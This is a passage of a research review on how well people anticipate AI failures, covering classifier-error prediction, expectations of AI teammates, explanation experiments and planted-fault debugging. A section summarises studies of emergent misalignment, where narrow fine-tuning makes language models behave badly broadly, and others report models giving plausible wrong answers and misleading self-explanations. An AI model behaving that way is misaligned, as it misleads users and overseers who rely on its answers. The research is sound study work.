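More fundamentally, none of these participants had to foresee an error. The researchers told them that each picture had produced a surprising answer, and they only had to identify that answer. Someone who can guess that a network called an orange a power drill, after being told that the network was wrong, might otherwise have expected it to recognize the orange.

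### Foreseeing that an error will occur

Participants in *When will AI misclassify?* (2023) had to predict errors on unaltered photographs that many different recognition systems consistently misclassify. For example, a system might label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella as a broom.

In the first of five experiments, people with no special training accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. They might have done this just by picking the odder photograph, but in the next three experiments they also predicted what the wrong answer would be. Oddness would not tell them, for example, that a machine would mistake an umbrella for a broom. The first four experiments offered two options at a time, so guessing would have been right half the time. In the last experiment, the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, and people could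 still anticipate the errors.

The stream resembles an operator's work more closely than a choice between two options does, but the skill's usefulness would still depend on how often the system fails. Suppose an operator flags 75% of the photographs that fool a machine and 25% of the others. If half of the photographs fool the machine, three in four of her warnings are correct. If 100 in 1,000 do, the same ability produces 75 correct warnings and 225 false ones, so only one in four is correct.

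The choice of photographs also made the task easier than the one a tester faces. A photograph that many systems misclassify is likely to contain something visible that explains the error, such as an umbrella made of broom-like straw. The researchers suggest that people can sense how easy or hard a natural image is to classify. Judging by Liu and colleagues' results, people relying on that sense would predict only some of a classifier's failures.

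### What people expect of an AI teammate

An operator who works with one system for months can learn from its past performance as well as from the current input. How much she can learn depends on the system's error boundary, which separates the inputs it handles from those on which it fails. A delivery robot that gets stuck whenever the pavement is wet has a simple boundary that its operator can learn in a week. If it gets stuck only when the pavement is wet, the sun is low and a parked car narrows the path, the boundary is more complex. If it gets stuck on half of all wet pavements and nothing visible distinguishes them from the other half, the boundary is inconsistent.

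Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied how such differences affect the people who work with a system. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports that this work showed people form an idea of when a system fails, but a weaker one as the error boundary becomes more complex and more random. The paper also cites evidence that a highly accurate system can reduce the performance of the team using it if people cannot predict its behaviour. This supports Porter and colleagues' preference for predictable failures over rarer ones that nobody can describe.

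Kelly and colleagues' experiment measured what people expect of an AI system before they know its record, and how much the record changes their expectations. In January 2023 they gave 203 online workers 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, with each set covering art history, video games, cities or mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right and how many another agent had got right. Some participants were estimating the score of a named person, and others that of an AI system. The researchers chose language models whose accuracy in each topic was close to that of the people, so a participant who judged them only by performance would have given similar estimates for both.

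The one third of participants who never learned any scores expected another person to get 0.8 more questions right per set than they had themselves, and an AI system to get 3.0 more. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for another person but hardly changed their estimate for an AI system.

This complicates Porter and colleagues' account, in which a tester without a decision model falls back on what she knows about people. The trivia players judged another person by comparison with themselves much more than they did a machine. They seem to have started by assuming that a machine is good at trivia questions, whatever the topic and however hard they seem to a person.

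Kelly and colleagues examined that assumption using item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing. In its basic form, the expected score of agent i on question set j depends on aᵢ − dⱼ, the agent's ability minus the difficulty of the set. A high score can come from high ability or an easy set, and data from many agents and sets separate the two. The researchers applied the model to the agents' real scores and to the scores participants expected, using the expected scores to estimate perceived ability. They then compared a version that gave each agent a single ability with one that gave each agent a separate ability for each topic.

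The version with four abilities better predicted participants' later estimates for both AI systems and people. So participants noticed that an AI system was stronger in some topics than in others. But even after seeing its scores, they expected its abilities in different topics to be much more closely correlated than another person's, although the real abilities were correlated to a similar degree in both groups.

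The consequences are clearest for the less accurate AI systems, where participants lowered their estimates in all four topics after the first round of scores. Their initial estimates for mathematics and video games had already been too low on average, so poor results in the other topics led them to move these two estimates further from the truth. An operator who reasons this way will distrust a system on tasks it does reliably because it failed at something else, or trust it at one task because it succeeded at another.

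Some caution about differences between topics was reasonable. When participants estimated the score on the last set in a topic, they had seen only three earlier scores for it, each based on 12 questions, and luck affects scores based on so few questions. A careful forecaster would keep her estimate for each topic close to the overall average until she had more data. But the shortage of data cannot explain why participants were more cautious about an AI system than about a person with similar scores.

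Participants estimated totals and did not predict which questions an agent would miss, so the experiment tested bounding more than the prediction of individual failures. People may also have particular reasons to expect machines to excel at trivia. The AI systems were language models that are now several generations old, and the public's expectations may have changed after years of experience with better ones.

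### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people decide what else a language model can do after asking it a question and seeing the answer. They call this inference the "human generalization function".

Let f be the model and x a question, and let t(x, f(x)) equal 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 otherwise. A standard benchmark has a fixed set of questions that occur with frequencies p(x), and the model's score is the sum of p(x) · t(x, f(x)) over all x. In use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think of the model. The frequency with which people put question x to model f, h(x | f), therefore replaces p(x), and performance becomes the sum of h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)). The human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), is the probability that a person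 assigns to the model answering x correctly after she has seen its answer to another question, x′.

Vafa and colleagues give an example in which a better model produces worse results because its user overestimates it. One model can do all arithmetic and nothing else. A second can do all arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is therefore at least as good on every question. A user tries both and correctly decides to use the first only for arithmetic. She sees the second solve a problem in multivariable calculus and concludes that it can do any mathematics. If she then gives it equal numbers of questions of the three kinds, it will get a third of them wrong, while the first model, which she uses only for arithmetic, will make no mistakes. The researchers prove that the weaker model can produce better results in this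 way whenever the other is at least as good on every question, provided that neither model gets everything right or everything wrong.

To find out how people generalise, the researchers drew questions from two collections widely used for testing language models, covering 79 tasks from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers did not name the model. They collected 18,972 such judgements.

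For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, since an answer about a television sitcom, say, should tell them little about basic arithmetic. The researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to produce a change, and trained software to predict when one would occur. Their best predictor was a fairly small language model. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that did not, it ranked the two correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the answer was right. The predictor estimated a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's mind, compared with 32% for a right one.

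Because people generalise in regular ways, a developer might be able to find the wrong answers that users will not expect, even though he cannot easily list every question that his model will get wrong. Vafa and colleagues give examples from the largest version of Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023. It worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at a sum with small whole numbers. It kept track of players swapping positions in a football team but failed on a nearly identical problem. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but could not identify which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong. In each case, seeing the right answer had made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

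The researchers then compared eight models, using the predictor to estimate what people would believe. A prediction with confidence b scores b if the model's answer is right and α(1 − b) if it is wrong, and they rescaled the total to between 0 and 1. The weight α is how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when her confidence is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

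GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, for the user who needs to be 50% sure. For the user who needs to be 99% sure, it scored lowest, at 0.379, behind much smaller models such as Alpaca, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model may do worse on the questions people choose to give it.

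The evidence for that reversal is weak. The gap between Alpaca and GPT-4 is 0.013, the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and GPT-4 was still ahead when the user needed to be 90% sure. It seems more important that, by a rough estimate, people would have been about 60% confident in wrong answers from any of the eight models. This estimate comes from the scores when α is 99, which all lie between 0.379 and 0.392. Almost the whole score at that setting comes from wrong answers, so it roughly equals the average doubt that people would have about questions the model gets wrong.

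These figures reflect models up to GPT-4 and what people believed about language models at the time. Vafa and colleagues expect those beliefs to change as people become more familiar with the technology. Participants also saw only one answer before making each estimate, while someone who uses a model every day has seen thousands.

### Questions that look easy

People also predict whether a model will fail on a question by how hard the question seems. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether that is a sound guide in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. (The first author is not the Zhou who worked with Firestone.) They examined 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the open BLOOM project. The tasks were adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming cities near a given place, answering science questions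 and rearranging information such as a timetable.

For most tasks, the researchers found a measurable feature that tracks how hard people think a question is. For addition it was the number of carries, and for anagrams the number of letters. They then used a survey to convert each feature into a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35. Turning "efe" into a word scores 18, and a 16-letter anagram scores 97.

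Models answered correctly less often as questions became harder for people, and the correlation was high for nearly every combination of model and task. It was much stronger than the one Liu and colleagues found for photographs, perhaps because these questions varied more in difficulty. The addition problems, for example, used numbers with anywhere from one to a hundred digits.

Human difficulty could help a tester rank questions by risk, but for most tasks it did not identify a level below which users could safely stop checking the answers. The models solved some very hard questions and still got some very easy ones wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct on even the easiest questions of any task, after allowing for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Only GPT-4 on science answered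 the easy questions almost perfectly.

Zhou and colleagues point out that failures were easier to predict when models were worse. Early language models could not add 20 and 183, so nobody used them for sums. Later models could do additions of 50 digits or more, and people began to use them as calculators, but a model might fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed if the user typed the same sum with a plus sign. The researchers tried 15 natural wordings of each task and found that newer models were less sensitive to wording overall, but still somewhat sensitive at every level of difficulty.

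Early models often avoided a question by changing the subject or not really answering, which gave users a useful warning. After developers trained models to follow instructions and satisfy users, the models avoided questions less often and gave plausible wrong answers much more often. People checking the answers to difficult questions frequently overlooked these errors. So some people who had not anticipated a failure also did not recognise it when they saw the answer.

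The failure rates in this study are for models from 2023 and earlier, so they don't indicate how often a current model gets an easy question wrong. A lower failure rate would not by itself give users the limit they want. If a model fails on one easy question in a thousand instead of one in five, people have more reason to stop checking and fewer examples from which to learn where it still fails.

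### Forecasting what training will do

Developers have the harder task of predicting how a model will behave after they train it further. Emergent misalignment shows why this is difficult. It occurs when a developer trains a language model on a narrow task and the model then behaves badly across a much wider range of requests, many unrelated to the training examples.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, but reports that researchers still dispute why such narrow training has such broad effects. Without an agreed cause, developers have little theory for predicting what will happen with a new model or a new set of examples.

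Past cases are an uncertain guide too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-source models and found the effect consistently in only two. It was concentrated in the DeepSeek and Qwen families, in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models had it more severely, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. Size therefore helps a forecaster, but it accounts for a little under half of the variation in severity (0.67² ≈ 0.45). The scoring problem also applies here. Someone who predicted no consistent misalignment in any of the 12 models would have been right about ten of them, an accuracy of 83%, but would have missed both models that showed it.

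How researchers measure the effect adds to the uncertainty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the amount of misalignment changed substantially when researchers scored the same outputs with a different judge or cut-off. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Whether a forecast counts as correct could therefore depend on the evaluation. A fair test of expert judgement would have to fix the judge and cut-off, and collect the forecasts, before training.

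Measuring the model may be a better way to forecast failures than reading the training examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activations on the evaluation questions before the narrow training began. From these they could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If this holds up, some of the information a forecaster needs is in the model before training, but nobody can see it by reading the training examples or talking to the model.

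Developers can also rely less on forecasting by checking more often. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90% of the performance on the task. This requires testing saved versions of the model during training, including for behaviour unrelated to the task. Developers have to know that misalignment is a possible side effect, but they don't have to predict whether it will occur in their model.

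### What feedback and experience improve

In Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment, two thirds of the players learned the real scores after every set. Their estimates of the other agent's performance improved rapidly over the first four to six sets and changed slowly after that. Feedback removed most of their initial overestimate of machines, but at the end they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions per set above people with nearly the same scores. For the less accurate agents, the difference was about 0.2.

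The experience did less to improve participants' knowledge of an agent's particular strengths and weaknesses. After four rounds, their estimates for the different topics were still too close to the agent's overall average, especially when the agent was an AI system. An operator with such experience may therefore know roughly how often a system fails but have a poor idea of where. Comparing her estimate of the overall error rate with the actual rate would not reveal this problem, because that estimate could be nearly right.

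Feedback also did little to correct people's view of themselves. Participants paired with the less accurate agents answered about three more questions per set correctly than the agents did. Although they saw both scores throughout the experiment, they still estimated that they and the agent scored roughly the same. This matters because a person choosing between a system's answer and her own needs to know which is more likely to be wrong.

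Practice may help people predict how a model will label individual pictures. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static-like images, participants became more accurate over the trials, with a correlation of 0.79 between a trial's position and its accuracy. The researchers suggest that familiarity with such images, or training, could help people anticipate a machine's answers. But the improvement may have come from elimination rather than learning. All eight images stayed available while the labels changed, so a participant who had already matched several images with confidence had fewer left to consider. Testing participants on new images after practice would show whether they had learned anything about the network.

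The order in which people see a model's outputs can matter too. Kelly and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people predicted a model's performance more accurately if their first impression of it was good. Vafa and colleagues found that wrong answers change more minds than right ones, which suggests that reliable systems may be harder to learn about because they produce few wrong answers. If a system fails once in a hundred outputs on average, an operator who watches 100 outputs has a 37% chance of seeing no failure (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A tester could show her known failures instead, but this would make the system look less reliable than it is unless she also learns the true failure rate.

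The trivia players' estimates were still inaccurate after 16 rounds, so Kelly and colleagues suggest supplementing the record of scores with an introduction to the system before work begins, or with explanations of its individual predictions.

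## Experiments on whether explanations improve those predictions

Kelly and colleagues suggested that people might learn things from explanations of individual predictions that they don't learn from a record of scores. Researchers test this idea in simulatability experiments, which compare how well people predict a system's behavior before and after they see explanations. In most of these experiments, people improved little or not at all. Explanations seem to have helped more in one game where the system's failures followed simple rules.

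### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Suppose a researcher shows a participant a film review with a LIME explanation and asks whether the model labelled the review positive. The explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so a participant who sees 0.93 can answer correctly without learning anything about the model.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) introduced two tests that avoid this problem. In the forward test, a participant studies 16 examples with their correct labels and the model's outputs. Then, without the examples in front of her, she predicts the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, which gives her baseline accuracy. She next studies the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicts the outputs for the same new inputs again. The new inputs never come with explanations, so she can improve only by applying what she learned from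 the examples.

In the counterfactual test, participants see an input, its true label and the model's output. They then predict the model's output for an altered version of the input, such as a review with a few words changed. In the second round, they also see an explanation of the original output, but none for the altered version.

Participants could not do well just by knowing the right answers. The model was wrong on half the inputs in the forward test, so someone who gave the true label every time would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, half the alterations changed the model's output. Participants also had to make a prediction for every input, because otherwise an explanation that covered only a few cases would have looked better than it was. One weakness of the design is that it counts any gain from seeing the same material twice as an effect of the explanations.

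### What the methods achieved

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 of their predictions about two models' outputs. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

The students saw either LIME's weights or one of four other explanations. Anchor gave a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model would very likely give the same output. The prototype method showed the stored case that the model treated as most similar to the input. The decision-boundary method changed the input step by step until the output flipped. A composite method combined LIME with these three. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. It groups the same predictions first by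 type of data and then by type of test. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
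| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the twenty changes are significant, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for LIME runs from about 2 to 20 points on income records and from about −9 to 11 on film reviews. The study therefore provides little evidence that any of the methods help, but some of them may still be useful.

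LIME may have done better on income records because every record has the same fields. Someone who learns from one record that education raises the prediction can apply that to the next one, whereas a word that matters in one review may not appear in another.

One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can omit what people need to predict a model's output. The model classified a review describing a "bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Its output became negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME had listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91, so its explanation did not suggest that these changes would matter. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" was enough to make a positive output likely, but the rule did not cover what would happen without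 that word. Only 7 of 13 predictions made after the explanations were correct.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions, so favourable opinions are weak evidence that an explanation helps people anticipate what a system will do. Similarly, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) reports that explanations increased users' trust in a game-playing system and their acceptance of it, but this does not establish that the users could predict its failures.

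### Baseball and its neighbours

Similar examples seem a natural way to explain an image classifier, because people can compare pictures without knowing any statistics. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested them on a classifier that decided whether photographs were about baseball. In the experiment, 149 online workers saw three blocks of 20 photographs and learned after each photograph what the classifier had answered. In the second and third blocks, one of the two groups also saw four "neighbours" of each photograph, the pictures that the network represented most similarly.

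By the last block, participants with neighbours predicted the classifier's answer correctly for 14.3 photographs out of 20, compared with 12.8 for those without, a highly significant difference. However, the classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so participants with neighbours did only about as well as someone who always predicted success. The score also combines caught failures with false alarms, so the number of the six errors that participants foresaw cannot be worked out from it.

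Participants appear to have relied on what the neighbours had in common. They did better than the other group when most of the neighbours belonged to the class the classifier chose, and worse when most did not. Glasgow and colleagues had deliberately included many photographs with neighbours of another class. They had also found the neighbours on a two-dimensional map that compressed the 4,096 numbers the classifier used, so a photograph could be close on the map without having the same influence on the output.

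Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at recognising baseball. The group shown neighbours labelled 98.9% of the photographs correctly before seeing any, but only 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two blocks. The other group stayed at about 98%. This side effect matters most for end users, who are supposed to catch the classifier's mistakes using their own judgement.

### Agents with hidden weaknesses

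Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), a team in DARPA's programme, reported a better result in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, using failures they had planted. They asked people to defend a base in the strategy game StarCraft II. Players could command all of their soldiers themselves or let an AI agent help. The researchers had made the agent stop attacking and walk towards the enemy in certain conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The agent performed badly in about a third of the attacks.

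Participants played alone, then with the agent, and then with the agent again after studying explanations of its recorded games. A typical explanation described an action and the circumstances that led to it, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map. Druce and colleagues report that the explanations improved participants' mental models and their results with the agent, and that they found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. Some players learned to lure enemies out of the bottom left quarter so that the agent would keep fighting.

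That is a practical use of anticipation, but *Brittle AI* leaves the full findings to another publication and doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the gains. An experimenter also taught the participants by leading a tutorial, showing contrasting examples of good and bad play, and having them read explanations aloud and reflect on them. An operator who saw the same screen without this teaching might learn less.

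Even with this help, some participants rejected correct explanations they had understood, because no human player would fail that way. Others said that the agent was scared of big enemies. The participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience in the game, and their expectations came from commercial game software carefully designed to behave sensibly.

The planted faults followed rules that could be stated in one sentence, but a naturally trained agent's behaviour may not follow such simple rules. Earlier in the project, the team had trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar, and it seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. Their software could not produce sensible explanations of its moves. When they removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, the agent's score collapsed. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general reason for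 making them. An explanation that fits one move of such an agent does not help predict what it will do in a slightly different position.

### Knowing the concepts without predicting the move

People can also learn to describe a system better without becoming better at predicting it. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, studied two versions of an interface that explained a game-playing agent. A product team had revised the original with GenderMag, a method for finding where software suits some problem-solving styles but not others. In the experiment, 69 participants with no background in AI watched two agents play games based on tic-tac-toe and predicted one agent's next move.

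Participants who used the revised version engaged more with the explanations and scored higher on the concepts they used to describe the agent's reasoning. The revision also reduced the gap between men and women by 45%. But it did not improve participants' predictions, and appears to have made them worse. One possible reason is that predicting a move takes an extra step: someone may know that the agent weighs its chance of winning against its chance of losing, and still be unable to work out which square it would rate highest on a given board. Researchers who want to know whether people can anticipate a system therefore need to ask for predictions as well as descriptions.

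### Telling people where the system fails

To help people know when a system fails, a developer could simply tell them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) calls such statements behaviour descriptions. For example, a developer might tell people that a model is right only 20% of the time on a certain type of input. Behaviour descriptions don't explain why a model fails.

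The researchers recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Each worker labelled 30 items alone, with an AI system's answers, or with those answers plus descriptions. The researchers had prepared the "AI" answers, which were right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 2 of 5 items in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another. For birds, the weak groups were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker that are easy to confuse. The descriptions appeared only with items from the weak groups.

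People with descriptions were significantly more accurate on the reviews and the birds than people working alone, but not on the satellite images, where people already got about 90% right. They were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions.

Knowing that an AI tends to fail on certain inputs is useful only if people also know what to do about it. Descriptions of these failures helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart on their own, did worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers, and recovered when a description warned them. With hotel reviews, the warnings made no significant difference on the groups where the AI was weak. This is surprising because each review was either genuine or fake, so participants could have reversed the AI's answer. On reviews with more than three exclamation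 marks, where the AI was right one time in five, always doing so would have made them right four times in five.

Cabrera and colleagues measured the accuracy of people's final labels, so their experiment does not directly test how well they predicted failures. Their method also requires somebody to have already found the weak groups and measured the failure rate in each. An end user can rely on a behaviour description instead of doing that work, but a tester does the work to produce the description.

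### The objection to prediction tasks

End users rarely need to predict a system's output, because they can see it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that prediction is a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the decisions people will actually make. They also argue that it forces people to study explanations they might otherwise ignore.

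Two experiments used the same photographs of meals and the same simulated AI, which judged whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage and was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation.

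People predicted the AI's answers correctly 64% of the time, whether its explanations showed similar meals or listed ingredients, and 62% preferred the similar meals. When people had to make the decision themselves, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, even though similar meals helped them more when the AI's recommendation was wrong. In those cases, people who saw similar meals decided correctly 63% of the time, compared with 48% for those who saw ingredient lists. The prediction scores did not reveal this difference.

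Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the difference. People who only have to make a decision can accept the recommendation without examining the reasons. When the researchers asked 11 more people to make the same decisions while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction experiment had. Speaking aloud may have made them pay attention. Reading explanations aloud may have had the same effect on the StarCraft players, so their gains may not carry over to a busy operator.

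The experiment behind this objection compared two explanations in one task, and its clearest reversal was in which explanation people preferred. It did not test whether people who predict an AI well also make better decisions with it, and the StarCraft study suggests that they can. The prediction task also lacked Hase and Bansal's main safeguard, because people saw an explanation of the same decision they had to predict. More importantly, the objection applies much more to end users than to testers. Predicting what a system will do is a large part of a tester's job, and she has good reason to study an explanation closely.

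In the decision experiment, people who saw explanations judged 74% of the meals correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw recommendations alone. This is one reason for optimism about end users, but accepting every recommendation would have given 75%, so even with explanations, people and the AI together did no better than the AI on its own.

### When a language model explains itself

Researchers have also tested whether a language model's explanation of its own answer helps people predict its answers to related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) found that explanations from the leading models of the time often gave people the wrong idea of how the models would answer related questions. Explanations that seemed more plausible did not help people predict any better.

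Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether explanations by GPT-4, an older model, helped 28 volunteers predict its answers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a variation. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might become one about a sports car. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of roughly 15 correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. People who become this much more confident with so little gain in accuracy may check the model less often than they should.

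The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also settled the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

Larger studies use language models in place of human predictors, and their results are more favourable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered questions such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models, with and without the explanation, then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects. If A₀ is the accuracy without explanations and A₁ the accuracy with them, the normalised gain is (A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀), the share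 of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved. For instance, a rise from 70% to 80% is a normalised gain of one third.

Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contained some information about the model that the other model lacked. But between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

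People may not gain as much as the software did. Hong and Roth tested both, and the language models gained about 15 or 30 points on average, depending on the model, while people gained 2. The models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. They also recorded how often the models guessed, so some of the models' gain may have come from guessing more often.

Language models may also start with an advantage that has nothing to do with explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, a language model given only the task and the category names scored above 70%. Always giving the correct label would have scored 50%, so the model must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly. Liu and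 colleagues found a similar overlap in errors between image classifiers, which people share to a lesser degree.

Hiding the category names did not solve the problem. When Poché and colleagues replaced them with labels such as "Class_0", the highest-scoring explanation revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon" but nothing about how the classifier worked. Mayne and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by subtracting the accuracy achieved without explanations, but they too used software rather than people to make the predictions.

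Other researchers ask a model to explain an answer by changing the input until the answer would change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models tended to make changes so large that the new answer was obvious, which tells a person little about the point at which the answer changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models more often found changes that altered their answers. However, one prompting method produced smaller, more human-looking changes that were less faithful to the model's behaviour.

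Training may improve such explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers, and the skill carried over to a common test in which a prompt contains a hint and the model has to say whether removing it would change its answer. The paper cautions that success with hints may not extend far. It cites work by Hase and Potts in which a method gained 35 points with hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions.

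### The next test and the current output

When a tester chooses her next test, she has no explanation of the result, because the system has not yet run the test. The forward test matches her position most closely, and none of Hase and Bansal's methods produced a significant gain there. If she already has one puzzling result and wants to know which variation would change it, the counterfactual test is a closer match. All five estimates in that test were positive, but only one was significant. Explanations therefore look more promising for exploring variations of a known case than for finding a new kind of failure. Even this may be optimistic, because the students judged alterations chosen by software, while a tester has to think of her own.

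An operator has the advantage of being able to check an explanation. If a lending model's explanation names income as the reason for a refusal, she can change only the income and run the model again. If the model still refuses, she has learned from one run that the explanation was incomplete or wrong. An explanation used this way only has to suggest a test worth running, and a misleading one does limited harm.

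An end user usually has to decide whether to accept or reject a single output. An explanation can accurately describe the model without showing whether that output is right. It helps when it exposes a mistake the user can recognise. In the experiment with meals, the AI once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the photograph with the four similar meals could see the error. When users can't recognise the mistake, as with a fake hotel review, even a good explanation or an accurate warning may not tell them the right answer.

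## Experiments on finding faults with explanations

A person who can predict a model's outputs may still not know what is wrong with it. To test whether explanations help people find faults, researchers usually train one sound model and one with a planted fault. They show people each model's outputs, with or without explanations, and ask whether the model is fit for use and what, if anything, is wrong with it.

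Researchers need ratings of the sound model as well as the defective one, because people who reject the defective model might reject any model. They also need a group that sees only the model's answers, since wrong answers alone might be enough for people to detect a fault. Several of the experiments below had no such group.

### Four planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested feature attribution on four kinds of defect in image classifiers. They first used software to compare heat maps, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

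To teach a network a shortcut, the researchers pasted every bird in the training pictures onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. Heat maps from 13 of the 15 attribution methods reflected this, scoring between 0.44 and 0.70 for similarity to an ideal map that put all the weight on the background. The other two methods scored below 0.08.

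To test whether heat maps reveal mislabelled data, the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. They then compared heat maps of the same picture from a model that had learned the right label and one that had learned the wrong label. The maps' similarity scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so a developer who looked at one map would have little chance of noticing that the label was wrong.

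A coding error can also reset some of a trained network's weights to their starting values. When the researchers did this on purpose, one family of attribution methods, which includes Guided Backpropagation, produced almost the same maps as before, even though the network's upper layers had lost everything they had learned. This is a serious defect in those methods, but it matters less for diagnosis. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that resetting weights makes the predictions wrong, so a developer would notice the fault from ordinary accuracy figures.

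The remaining defect was a mismatch between the inputs and the training data. The researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on clothing and to others trained on other data, such as handwritten digits. With the simplest attribution method, the maps from the clothing and digit networks had a similarity of 0.70, but the correlation between their rankings of the pixels was 0.001. A person looking at the maps could easily miss this difference, which software could measure.

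### What 54 people relied on

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's labels and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale.

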